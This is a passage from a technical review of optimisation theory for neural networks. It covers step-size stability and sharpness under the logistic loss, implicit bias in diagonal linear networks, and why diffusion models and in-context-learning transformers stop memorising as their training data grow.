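The factor $n^2\gamma$ comes from how much the function can bend. Neighbouring predictions can differ by $2\gamma$ over a distance of $2/(n-1)$, so the slope can change by up to $2\gamma(n-1)$ at each of about $n$ points. If the two weights of each neuron have the same size, the squared gradient of a prediction is at most of the same order as the total slope change, plus a constant. The factor $e^{-\gamma}$ is the curvature of the loss, which shrinks as $\gamma$ grows.

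For $n=100$, and leaving out the unknown constant, the bound gives:

| Confidence γ | Bound on the sharpness | Step size up to which such a fit is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.00041 | 4,900 |
| 30 | 0.000000028 | 71 million |

With the squared loss, an exact fit to 100 noisy labels is far too sharp for any of these step sizes. But with the logistic loss, a network can be wrong about the true function almost everywhere and still be arbitrarily flat if its predictions are confident enough. Flatness alone therefore cannot guarantee generalisation in classification.

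### Roughness where predictions are uncertain

The loss only flattens where the network is confident, so stability still limits bending where it is not. Qiao and Wang choose a threshold $\gamma$ and count the training points with $|f(x_i)|\le\gamma$. If there are $n_\gamma$ of them and all inputs lie in $[-x_{\max},x_{\max}]$ with $x_{\max}\ge1$, then every stable solution satisfies

$$1+2\int|f''(x)|\,h_\gamma(x)\,dx\;\le\;\frac{n}{n_\gamma\,s(\gamma)}\Big(\frac2\eta+2x_{\max}L\Big).$$

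The weight $h_\gamma$ is the earlier weight $g$ computed using only the uncertain points. The limit is strict if many points are uncertain and imposes no constraint if none are.

The inequality also suggests why GD might not reach the flat solutions in the table. Suppose a network fits 100 random labels with the same confidence $\gamma$ everywhere. By the roughness estimate for one-dimensional inputs, its sharpness is at least about 140 at $\gamma=1$, 150 at $\gamma=2$, 24 at $\gamma=5$ and 0.3 at $\gamma=10$. Predictions usually start near zero, so if they all grew together, GD would have to cross a region too sharp for any step size above about 0.013. With only 10 labels, the same estimate stays below 2, the stability limit at $\eta=1$, so it gives no reason to expect such a barrier. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because a network could avoid the barrier by becoming confident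 about some examples before others.

To turn the roughness limit into an error guarantee, Qiao and Wang need some predictions to stay uncertain. They assume that each label is random, with a probability that depends smoothly on $x$, and that the learned function's expected loss approaches the best possible value as $n$ grows, however slowly. The network then cannot make confident predictions over a long stretch of $x$ where the true probabilities are close to even, because confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Stability limits how much the learned function bends there, and the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2/5}$, close to the best possible rate.

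This holds only in the interior of the region where the true labels are uncertain, and only if predictions are bounded and the training loss there is no higher than that of the true function. Bounded predictions is a strong assumption because it rules out confident overfitting solutions from the start. Qiao and Wang show that it holds if the weights grow slowly enough with $n$ and training succeeds, which they observed in their experiments.

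### Small and large samples in practice

Qiao and Wang trained networks of 400 neurons on 80, 160 or 400 points between −2 and 2. The probability of a positive label rose from 27% at the ends of this range to 73% in the middle. When GD started from random weights, its predictions did not become confident without limit, even with step sizes close to 1. It learned simple functions at large step sizes and fit more of the noise at small ones, which gave the same U-shaped error curve as with the squared loss. For a fixed step size, more data reduced the error, while the total slope change of the learned function did not grow.

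Ten points with coin-flip labels gave the opposite result. Training 20 neurons with $\eta=1$ for 100,000 steps fitted all ten labels, and the loss went to zero. The sharpness fell towards zero, with some ups and downs, and never hovered at $2/\eta$.

The flat solutions still exist for larger samples, and GD stays with them if it starts there. Qiao and Wang started GD from networks that already fitted 80 labels, with a confidence of about 5 in one run and 10 in another. Over a million steps, the predictions very slowly became more confident. Each run used the largest step size that did not make GD diverge, which was 0.005 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The bound above predicts a ratio of about 74 between these step sizes, and the actual ratio was 100.

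An older theorem also starts from a network that already fits the data. Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2021), in *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?*, studied networks with a smoothed ReLU and fixed output weights. They proved that GD drives the logistic loss to zero at a rate of $1/t$, for any width, if the loss starts below $1/n^{1+C}$ for some constant $C$. A single misclassified example adds at least $0.69/n$ to the loss, so for large $n$, a network with a loss this low already classifies every training example correctly. The theorem uses a step size that grows as the loss falls, rather than a constant one.

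They also gave a case where GD reaches this point from random weights. If the inputs form four tight clusters, two for each class, with opposite classes well separated, a sufficiently wide network gets there in one step. Every example in a cluster has the same label, so there is no label noise to fit.

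## Does a larger step size lead to a better solution?

A larger step size leads to a better solution in some problems and a worse one in others. The argument for large steps is that they make GD settle at flatter solutions, and that flatter solutions predict better. The first claim has strong support for full-batch GD, which cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, but the second is much less certain. Diagonal linear networks are useful for testing both claims because researchers can write down which interpolating solution GD selects.

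### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network with two layers computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_iv_ix_i ,$$

so it is a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. GD trains $u$ and $v$ instead of $\beta$, which changes the exact fit it ends at.

Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, start every $u_i$ at $\sqrt2\,\alpha$ and every $v_i$ at 0. They build on a 2020 result by Woodworth and colleagues, that gradient flow from this start converges to the exact fit with the smallest value of

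$$\psi_\alpha(\beta)=\frac12\sum_i\Big(\beta_i\,\text{arcsinh}\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}-\sqrt{\beta_i^2+\alpha^4}+\alpha^2\Big).$$

If $\alpha$ is large, this function is roughly proportional to the sum of squares $\sum\beta_i^2$, and training is lazy. If $\alpha$ is small, it is roughly proportional to the sum of absolute values $\sum|\beta_i|$. Minimising that sum usually gives a sparse solution, in which many coefficients are zero.

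The example from the first section, with input $(1,2)$ and label 5, shows the change:

| Initial scale α | Solution of gradient flow | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 5.0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.81, 2.09) | 5.0 | 2.91 |
| 0.1 | (0.11, 2.44) | 6.0 | 2.56 |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 2.49) | 6.2 | 2.51 |

Gradient flow gives $\beta_i=\alpha^2\sinh(2sx_i)$, where $s$ grows during training and is the same for both coefficients. When $\alpha$ is small, $s$ has to become large before the prediction reaches 5. At that point $\sinh$ is almost exponential, so the coefficient with the larger input becomes much larger than the other.

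### How the step size changes the effective scale

A GD step changes each pair of weights in the same way as in the two-parameter model. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $\beta_i$, the step multiplies the imbalance $u_i^2-v_i^2$ by $1-\eta^2g_i^2$. The imbalance starts at $2\alpha^2$, so what remains of it at the end of training defines an effective initial scale for each coefficient:

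$$\alpha_{\infty,i}^2=\alpha^2\prod_t\big|1-\eta^2g_{i,t}^2\big| .$$

Even and colleagues prove that if GD or SGD converges to an exact fit, this fit minimises the function above with $\alpha_{\infty,i}$ in place of $\alpha$, apart from a small correction. Larger steps usually remove more of the imbalance, which makes the effective scale smaller. This suggests that larger steps favour sparse solutions.

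They don't always do so, because some coefficients may lose more of their imbalance than others. For small $\alpha$, training approximately minimises

$$\sum_i\log\frac{1}{\alpha_{\infty,i}}\,|\beta_i| .$$

A coefficient that has lost more imbalance gets a higher weight in this sum, so training holds it closer to zero.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extend the analysis to any number of layers. They bound the correction to the gradient-flow solution and show that this correction vanishes as the step size shrinks.

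### Why large steps help SGD but can hurt GD

Even and colleagues trained a diagonal network on 20 samples with 30 Gaussian inputs. Only three inputs affected the labels, there was no noise, and $\alpha$ was 0.1. As the step size increased, the test loss of SGD with one example per step fell, while the test loss of full-batch GD rose. The differences were largest just below the step sizes at which training diverged.

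The first gradients largely explain this. Suppose the three relevant coefficients are all 1 and training starts from $\beta=0$. The expected squared gradient is then:

| Method | Relevant coefficient | Irrelevant coefficient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD on all 20 samples | 1.2 | 0.15 | 8 |
| SGD on one sample | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |

GD therefore removes imbalance mainly from the coefficients it should keep, so it penalises them most. With SGD, a single example produces gradients of similar size on all coefficients, so the penalty stays nearly uniform across them while the effective scale shrinks. Even and colleagues saw both patterns in 100 runs with 50 samples and 100 inputs, of which four were relevant. They also show that the total reduction in imbalance is roughly proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, so at the same step size it is about $n$ times larger for SGD than for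 GD.

They prove convergence only for step sizes below a limit that depends on the data, and they describe training near divergence informally. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) had already found a benefit of noise by studying a continuous-time version of SGD.

The curvature also explains why large steps can hurt GD. In the example with input $(1,2)$, the sharpness at any exact fit is at least $2|\beta_1|+8|\beta_2|$, with equality when $|u_i|=|v_i|$ for both coefficients. The sparse solution $(0,2.5)$ therefore has sharpness at least 20 and is stable only for $\eta\le0.1$. At $\eta=0.11$, every stable exact fit has $\beta_1\ge0.91$. Increasing the step size by 10% thus forces GD most of the way back to the minimum-norm solution $(1,2)$, however small the initial weights are.

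Zhang and Karbasi (2024), in *Criteria and Bias of Parameterized Linear Regression under Edge of Stability Regime*, analyse this kind of problem with one sample and two inputs. Below the stability limit of the sparse solution, GD may oscillate at first, but its final distance from that solution vanishes as the initial weights shrink. Slightly above the limit, GD still reaches an exact fit, but its distance from the sparse solution depends on how far the step size exceeds the limit. Shrinking the initial weights then no longer brings GD closer to the sparse solution, and only prolongs the oscillation by an amount proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$.

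### Inputs whose average is not zero

Full-batch GD can also benefit from large steps. *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (2022) proves that when the inputs have a nonzero mean, a large step size can lead GD to sparse solutions even where gradient flow would stay in the lazy regime. The proof uses an upper bound on a weighted sum of the coefficients' absolute values at stable minima.

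One can derive a limit of this kind with the averaging argument used earlier for ReLU networks. If input $i$ has average $\bar x_i$, the sharpness at an exact fit satisfies

$$\lambda_{\max}(H)\ge\sum_i\bar x_i^2\,(u_i^2+v_i^2)\ge2\sum_i\bar x_i^2\,|\beta_i| .$$

A stable exact fit therefore satisfies $\sum\bar x_i^2|\beta_i|\le1/\eta$. If all the averages are 1, the step size limits the sum of absolute coefficients. If they are all 0, as they are on average in the experiments of Even and colleagues, the inequality doesn't limit the coefficients. If they differ, the limit is strictest for inputs with large averages, which may be the relevant ones.

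### Two ways to measure flatness

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, use diagonal networks to show that no single measure of flatness suits every problem. Take uncorrelated inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose $|u_i|=|v_i|$. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is then $2\max|\beta_i|$, whereas the sum of the eigenvalues is $2\sum|\beta_i|$. (Both formulas are exact only with at least as many samples as inputs, so they are a rough guide for overparameterised models.)

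The step size in full-batch GD limits the largest eigenvalue, which favours spreading the same total over many coefficients. For example, the coefficient vectors $(3,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$ have the same sum of eigenvalues, 6, but their largest eigenvalues are 6 and 2. Favouring spread-out coefficients is good only if the true coefficients are spread out too.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 diagonal networks with different step sizes and initial weights. Each network had 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant. A rescaled sum of eigenvalues had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the test loss. Ranking the same networks by their largest eigenvalue could give the opposite order.

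Rescaling a network's weights can change the flatness of a solution without changing the function. Dinh and colleagues pointed this out for ReLU networks in 2017, and Kamber and Parhi prove a version for linear recurrent networks. Multiplying the input weights by $c$ and dividing the output weights by $c$ makes the sharpness grow at least in proportion to $c^2$ for large $c$, so a sharp solution can predict exactly as well as a flat one.

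This means a solution's sharpness doesn't prove it predicts badly, but very flat solutions may still predict well. It also doesn't affect results that compare functions by their flattest implementations, such as the roughness limits for ReLU networks.

### Comparisons of trained networks

To avoid the problem of rescaling, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness, which is how far the loss can rise when each weight changes by at most a fixed percentage of its own size. Because confident predictions flatten the classification loss, the researchers repeated the measurements after scaling the outputs to a standard spread. They then calculated rank correlations between sharpness and test error, where a positive value means that flatter models tend to do better.

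| Models | Result |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2% | Correlation near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP image models, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful prediction of ImageNet error; flatter models did worse on drawings and other unusual images |
| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned with different random seeds | Correlation of at most 0.04 |
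| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | −0.68 without rescaled outputs |

For the last two rows, they trained 200 networks of each type and kept those with at most 1% training error. For both types, networks trained with larger step sizes tended to have lower adaptive sharpness, but networks with lower sharpness did not reliably have lower test error.

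Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, so flatness may help to compare runs that differ in little else. Jiang and colleagues had earlier found sharpness to be among the best predictors of test error on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Fine-tuning CLIP with a large step size did harm for a reason unrelated to noise. Training on a much larger dataset had given CLIP features that made it robust to unusual images, and large steps changed more of those features.

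These comparisons show that a practitioner can't pick the best model by its flatness alone. They don't directly test GD with a constant step size, because the CIFAR-10 networks were trained using SGD with momentum and a changing step size, and the other models came from earlier projects with varied settings.

### When SGD prefers sharper solutions

For SGD, even the first claim has exceptions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano et al., 2026) studies deep linear networks with several outputs and noisy labels. It uses an established approximation in which SGD with small steps minimises the training loss plus $\eta/4$ times the average squared gradient of a batch. Under this approximation, among solutions with the same training loss, SGD is biased towards those whose gradients vary least from batch to batch.

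Low fluctuation is not the same as low curvature. Suppose the noise on output $j$ is independent and has standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and write $\nabla f_j$ for the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. At a global minimum where the noise remains unfitted, the two quantities for a single example are, on average,

$$\text{curvature}=\sum_j\|\nabla f_j\|^2,\qquad\text{fluctuation}=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\|\nabla f_j\|^2 .$$

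Curvature here means the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. SGD makes the noisy outputs less sensitive to changes in the weights, even if this makes the less noisy ones more sensitive. If every output is equally noisy, the sum that SGD minimizes is proportional to the curvature, so SGD selects the flattest solution. Otherwise it selects a sharper one.

When one of two outputs has 10 times the noise of the other, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a curvature 2.3 times the minimum in a simple two-layer network and about 6 times the minimum in a very deep one. This ratio grows without limit as the noise becomes more unequal. More unequal noise also led to sharper solutions in their experiments with ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch GD during training, the sharpening stopped.

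The theory doesn't contradict the stability limit, because it assumes small steps and doesn't cover larger ones. The effect it describes is also absent in networks with a single output, because there is no second output whose noise could differ. At an interpolating solution every example's gradient is zero, so fluctuations don't favor one exact fit over another. The result therefore matters mainly for networks that learn many outputs without fitting their noise. Xu and colleagues suggest language models as an example, because some words are much easier to predict than others.

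### Sequences longer than those in training

Kamber and Parhi found a case in which large steps led full-batch GD to flatter solutions that performed worse. They trained linear recurrent networks with constant step sizes to predict the next item in 16,384 sequences from a simple random system. The networks had a memory of 128 numbers and trained on 4, 8 or 16 steps of each sequence.

With so much memory, every global minimum makes the same predictions up to the training length. The minima differ only on longer sequences, so any difference in performance there comes from which minimum GD reaches.

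Kamber and Parhi tested the networks on sequences of 10,000 steps. Runs with $\eta=0.016$ and $\eta=0.017$ stayed below the edge of stability and came close to the best possible predictor for the system. Every run that reached the edge did worse, with an error that either levelled off at a higher value or grew without limit. Among these runs, larger steps led to flatter minima but worse results.

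The cause appears to be the matrix that updates the memory. If one of its eigenvalues is 1.1, an old signal only about doubles over 8 time steps, but it becomes enormous over thousands. At the edge of stability, larger step sizes led to matrices with larger eigenvalues among those that affect the predictions. The sharpness of the training loss depends only on how the matrix behaves over the length of the training sequences, so a network can reach a flat minimum and still fail on longer sequences.

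Kamber and Parhi hypothesise that minima with larger eigenvalues can be flatter, which would explain why large steps lead to them, but they haven't proved it. Their result may also not apply to other architectures. They cite a 2022 study by Anil and colleagues in which larger step sizes improved the performance of transformers on long sequences.

### When does the bias help?

There is also evidence that large steps simplify what nonlinear networks learn. In experiments by Andriushchenko and others, which Even and colleagues cite, the loss under large-step SGD stopped falling for a while and the network moved towards simpler predictors. This fits Even and colleagues' own result for SGD on diagonal networks, but a simpler predictor is better only if the task has a simple solution.

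Experiments by Kwag and colleagues suggest why results differ so much between tasks. At the edge of stability, the push towards lower sharpness helps a group of examples if reducing their loss also reduces the sharpness. To estimate this, they measured the share of each group's squared gradient along the sharpest direction. When training reached the edge, this share was close to 1 for the artificially distorted images and below 0.2 for images near the class boundary.

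To keep its advantage, a group of images also needs gradients that stay large. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradients of the distorted images shrank once the network had learned them, and the mislabelled images then had the advantage.

In a harder task, telling cats from dogs, the images near the class boundary were the most unusual group and gained most from training at the edge. The network that stayed at the edge was also better at classifying such images after small changes designed to fool it. When Kwag and colleagues distorted the artificial outliers more strongly, those outliers gained most, and the network that had left the edge became more robust. These robustness tests used only 50 test images and one random seed, so they are weak evidence that larger steps improve or harm robustness in general.

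For full-batch GD, a larger step size is most likely to help when the desired solution has a flatter implementation than the alternatives that small steps reach. This condition holds for noisy labels in one dimension, because following the noise requires sharp bends. It fails when a network can memorise each point separately, when the relevant inputs affect the curvature most, or when the test depends on behaviour that the training loss doesn't measure.

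Even in a favourable case, only some step sizes help. Suppose a diagonal network's inputs all have an average of 1, and the absolute values of the coefficients sum to 6 in the solution that gradient flow would reach but to 3 in the true solution. The stability limit prevents GD from settling at the gradient flow solution at step sizes above 1/6 and at the true one above 1/3, though either cutoff may be lower. Below 1/6, GD may still settle at the gradient flow solution, which is the worse fit.

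## Do diffusion models and transformers stop memorising as their training data grow?

In experiments so far, both stop memorising as their training data grow. Diffusion models trained on enough images generate new images instead of copies, and transformers trained on enough regression tasks can solve new ones from examples in the prompt. The reasons seem to differ. Memorising a large dataset mostly takes diffusion models longer than they are trained for, while the cause in transformers is less clear.

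A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In training, its network learns to recover an image $x$ from $y$, a copy of $x$ with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\nu$.

These models are a clean test of whether training reaches an exact fit, because the minimiser of the training loss has a known formula. For $n$ training images, the best guess at the clean image is

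$$D^*(y)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(y)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(y)\propto e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\nu^2}.$$

$D^*$ is a weighted average of the training images, and at low noise nearly all the weight goes to the one closest to the noisy input. A network that computed $D^*$ would therefore turn noise into copies of its training images, so a model that makes new images cannot have reached the minimum of the training loss. The loss of $D^*$ is positive, since two different images can lead to the same noisy one, but it approaches zero as $\nu$ shrinks, so $D^*$ plays the role of an interpolating solution.

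In regression, a network can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict fairly well. But Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* that memorisation and generalisation are mutually exclusive in diffusion models. $D^*$ itself would stop producing copies only if $n$ grew exponentially with the number of pixels.

### Two networks that learn the same faces

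Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained U-Nets, which are convolutional networks for image-to-image tasks, on sets of 1 to 100,000 face photographs. Each network had 7.6 million parameters, and each photograph measured 80 by 80 pixels. For each training set size, they trained two networks on separate sets of photographs and gave both the same starting noise.

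With up to 100 photographs, each network reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, the results resembled a training image with some parts distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that didn't resemble anything in either training set, although from some starting noise they produced different faces. This similarity is stronger evidence against memorisation than equal training and test errors, because it shows that the learned function hardly depends on which photographs the network saw. The pattern also held for pictures of bedrooms and for a smaller convolutional network.

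The experiment doesn't establish what caused the change. The largest training sets contained 640 million pixels, 84 times the number of parameters, so the network may have been too small to memorise them. Every network made 1,000 passes through its data, so those trained on 100,000 images took about 100 times as many steps as those trained on 1,000. Training time alone therefore probably can't explain the change.

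### Large steps and the irregular minimiser

*Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) proposes that SGD with a large step size can't settle at $D^*$ because $D^*$ bends too much. The paper studies the score, $(D(y)-y)/\nu^2$, which points from a noisy image towards cleaner ones.

For two training points at −1 and 1, the formula gives $D^*(y)=\tanh(y/\nu^2)$. At $\nu=0.2$ and $y=0.1$, the best guess is 0.99, so a point just right of the middle moves almost all the way to 1. The slope of the score differs between the middle and the training points by $1/\nu^4$, which is 625 at $\nu=0.2$ and 10,000 at $\nu=0.1$. If the points came from a Gaussian distribution, the true score would be a straight line.

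For $n$ points on a line whose smallest gap is $\Delta$, Wu and colleagues prove that the weighted roughness of the optimal score is at least $n\Delta^3/(4096\,\nu^4)$ at low noise. (This leaves out a factor close to 1, and their weight function differs slightly from $g$.) A two-layer ReLU network at a stable minimum has a weighted roughness of at most $1/(2\eta)$, plus terms that vanish with the training loss. They also show that any network with a low enough loss has a roughness of at least $n^2\Delta/(2048\,\nu^2)$. Together, these bounds give their main theorem. If the noise is low enough and

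$$\eta>\frac{4096\,\nu^2}{n^2\Delta},$$

the loss at a stable minimum exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least a fixed positive amount.

Unlike the regression theorems, this one also covers minima with a knot on a training input, because the fresh noise in each step smooths the loss. It holds for GD on the loss averaged over all noise too, so it doesn't depend on the randomness of SGD.

However, the guaranteed gap is tiny, so the theorem allows a network to come extremely close to the minimum without reaching it. The gap is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the largest output weight allowed. Wu and colleagues allow weights of order $1/\nu^6$ so that the network can represent the optimal score, which makes the gap shrink like $\nu^{20}$.

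The theorem also doesn't explain why more data helps. Among random points on an interval, the smallest gap is of order $1/n^2$, so $n$ cancels from the condition on $\eta$. The theorem also requires noise well below that gap, so it covers only lower and lower noise levels as $n$ grows. At a fixed noise level, adding points on a line eventually makes the optimal score smoother, whereas a curve that has to pass through noisy labels becomes less smooth as points are added. Wu and colleagues leave the role of $n$ open.

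In one experiment, a network of 1,000 neurons learned the score of 20 random points. It ended further from the optimal score when the step size was larger or the noise was lower. In another, a diffusion model trained on 10 points in the plane with a step size of $\eta=0.05$ generated points close to the training data. With $\eta=2$, its output was close to a Gaussian distribution fitted to those points. That was a good result because the data were Gaussian. But large steps limit the roughness of the score, which pushes it towards a straight line, and a linear score can only generate Gaussian data. Large steps could therefore also erase real structure in other data.

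When the researchers raised the dimension from 10 to 400 at a fixed step size, memorisation weakened. They attribute this to the larger distances between points. In regression on a ball, by contrast, more dimensions made noise easier to fit.

### A waiting time that grows with the dataset

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) held the step size fixed and measured when the model began to copy its training images. They trained a U-Net with 4 million parameters on training sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels, using SGD with momentum and $\eta=0.01$. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

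Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. The network began copying training images after about 300 steps per image. With 1,024 images, it had made no copies by 190,000 steps, but by 1.62 million steps, 47% of its output was copied.

Dividing the number of steps by 300 gives the dataset size at which copying is just starting:

| Training steps | Largest dataset that the network has begun to copy |
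|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 330 images |
| 1 million | about 3,300 images |
| 10 million | about 33,000 images |

If the same rate held for a million images, the model would begin copying its training images after 300 million steps. At the speed Bonnaire and colleagues report, two modern GPUs would need about ten months to run that many steps.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether copying starts later with more images only because the network sees each image less often. They trained on sets of 128 to 512 images and used every image at every step, so after a given number of steps the network had seen each image equally often, whatever the size of the training set. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to $n$.

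They explain the delay with a simpler model that has $p$ neurons with frozen random input weights and trains only the output weights. The data are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. The loss is then quadratic, and the eigenvalues set the speed of training, as in linear regression. When $p$ is much larger than $n$ and $n$ much larger than $d$, two groups of eigenvalues matter:

- About $d$ eigenvalues are of order $p/d$. Training along these directions learns the part of the score that all samples share.
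- About $n$ eigenvalues are of order $p/n$. Training along these directions fits the particular sample.

Memorising therefore takes about $n/d$ times as long as learning the distribution. A larger step size can't remove this factor, because the first group limits the stable step size and the second determines how long memorising takes. In this model, GD can still reach the minimum eventually. If $n$ exceeds $p$, the model can no longer memorise the sample.

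Among U-Nets with 1 to 16 million parameters, the time to reach each phase was inversely proportional to the network's width. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) also found that overparameterised diffusion models generalise before they memorise. That order isn't guaranteed, though. When the paper's diffusion model was trained on moderate numbers of sentences from a simple artificial grammar, it learned only the lowest-level rules before it began to memorise.

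### Comparing the two explanations

The runs of Bonnaire and colleagues favour the second explanation for image models. The step size was the same for every dataset, and the networks began to copy once they had trained long enough. Instability may have kept them from reaching $D^*$ exactly, but nearly half of their output was still copied from the training data.

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) tested both ideas on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, using Adam and U-Nets of 3 to 201 million parameters. The number of steps before memorisation began was again proportional to $n$. Larger steps reduced this number, but less than proportionally, so memorisation began later when measured in steps times step size. Larger steps also improved the best image quality reached before memorisation, but had little effect afterwards. The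 stability limit describes where training can end, so it doesn't directly explain an improvement that appears earlier in training.

This finding also complicates the experiments of Wu and colleagues, who used more steps at smaller step sizes to keep the number of steps times the step size equal. If progress per step grows more slowly than step size, their large-step runs may have been less far along in training as well as less stable.

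Marion and Wu found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before memorisation, so memorisation began after a fixed number of passes through the data. This is harder to reconcile with the work of Bonnaire and colleagues, who found that the number of steps grew with $n$ even when they trained on all images at once. If Marion and Wu's result held for batches of any size, that number would not depend on $n$. Increasing the batch size may speed up memorisation only when batches are small, like the batches of 16 to 128 that Marion and Wu used.

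Marion and Wu attribute the absence of memorisation in large models largely to early stopping and the linear delay, but others disagree. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) calls it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise at all. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) found that their output becomes relatively more similar to the training images as training continues, so a model can favour its training data without producing copies. Marion and Wu show that common quality scores fail to detect even outright copying, because they compare whole collections of images, and the training and test sets are too alike as collections.

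### Transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

A transformer can often work out a rule from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many tasks a transformer must train on before it can solve new ones.

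Each task was a weight vector with eight entries, and a prompt held up to 16 inputs with noisy labels from one task. The inputs and noise were always new, but the tasks came from a fixed list of $M$. The predictor with the lowest training loss takes a weighted average of the listed tasks:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

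This has the same form as $D^*$, with stored tasks in place of stored images. It predicts poorly on tasks that aren't stored. For those, the best predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

An eight-layer transformer behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on up to 64 tasks, and moved towards ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold between the two behaviours by training on more prompts per task. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, this extra training made the transformer more like the memorising predictor. With more than about 33,000, it made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

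They also checked whether the transformers had not trained for long enough. A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long didn't move the threshold. With fewer tasks, its predictions first approached those of ridge regression and then moved away, after a number of steps roughly proportional to $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks. At that rate, four times as many tasks would only about double the number of steps before the predictions moved away. Above about 1,000 tasks, however, the timing no longer followed this rule.

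Other evidence suggests that transformers trained on few tasks reach a different minimum from one trained on unlimited tasks. Raventós and colleagues moved in a straight line between the weights of a transformer trained on unlimited tasks and those of one trained on a limited number. They found a large loss barrier if the second had seen fewer than about 8,000 tasks, but no high-loss barrier if it had seen many. Boursier and Flammarion cite these runs, along with diffusion models, as examples of an optimisation threshold, and suggest a mechanism like early alignment. Diffusion models fit that description less well, because their threshold keeps rising with training time.

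Instability is hard to assess in these runs. Raventós and colleagues used Adam with the largest step size that trained stably, but the step size rose and then fell during training, so the memorising solution could have become stable only near the end, when little time was left to reach it.

### Two thresholds in one transformer

A more detailed study suggests that what looks like a single threshold may have two causes. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A transformer can memorise the chains and recognise which one produced a sequence, or it can estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence. Only the second method works for new chains.

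| Number of chains | What the transformer does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises without first learning the general method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learns the general method, then memorises later |
| Above about 7,000 | Keeps the general method |

The first threshold arises because two groups of weights compete during training, one for memorisation and one for the general method. Whichever predicts better early on gets larger updates and suppresses the other. Gibson and colleagues about doubled the threshold by slowing the learning of the general method without changing the network. They raised it tenfold by giving the network the identity of each chain, which sped up memorisation.

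The second threshold seems to come from limited capacity. In a simplified model of the memorising part, removing one hidden layer from the block that turns a recognised chain into predictions lowered the threshold tenfold. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from the time between learning the general method and starting to memorise. This time grows like $1/(7000-K)^2$, so halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the wait. Close to the threshold, an experiment of practical length would have trouble telling whether memorisation starts very late or never, so the fourfold extension by Raventós and colleagues may not have been long enough.

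Capacity doesn't obviously explain the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. Making the small transformer larger raised its threshold, but widening the eight-layer one did not. The transformer also beat a blurred version of the memorising predictor on new tasks, so it did more than memorise the training tasks imprecisely.

Other work finds similar effects of diversity in simpler models. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss always falls, while the test loss eventually rises if there are few tasks and keeps falling if there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel method with a model that learns features. Training on more tasks improved both on unseen tasks, but made the kernel method less accurate on the tasks it had trained on. The total number of prompts was fixed, so adding tasks also left fewer prompts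 for each. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity by how little the subspaces containing the tasks overlap, and finds that greater diversity speeds up training and improves generalisation.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Each possible cause predicts a different response to three changes in training:

| Why the model doesn't memorise | Train much longer at the same step size | Reduce the step size and continue | Start from a network that already memorises |
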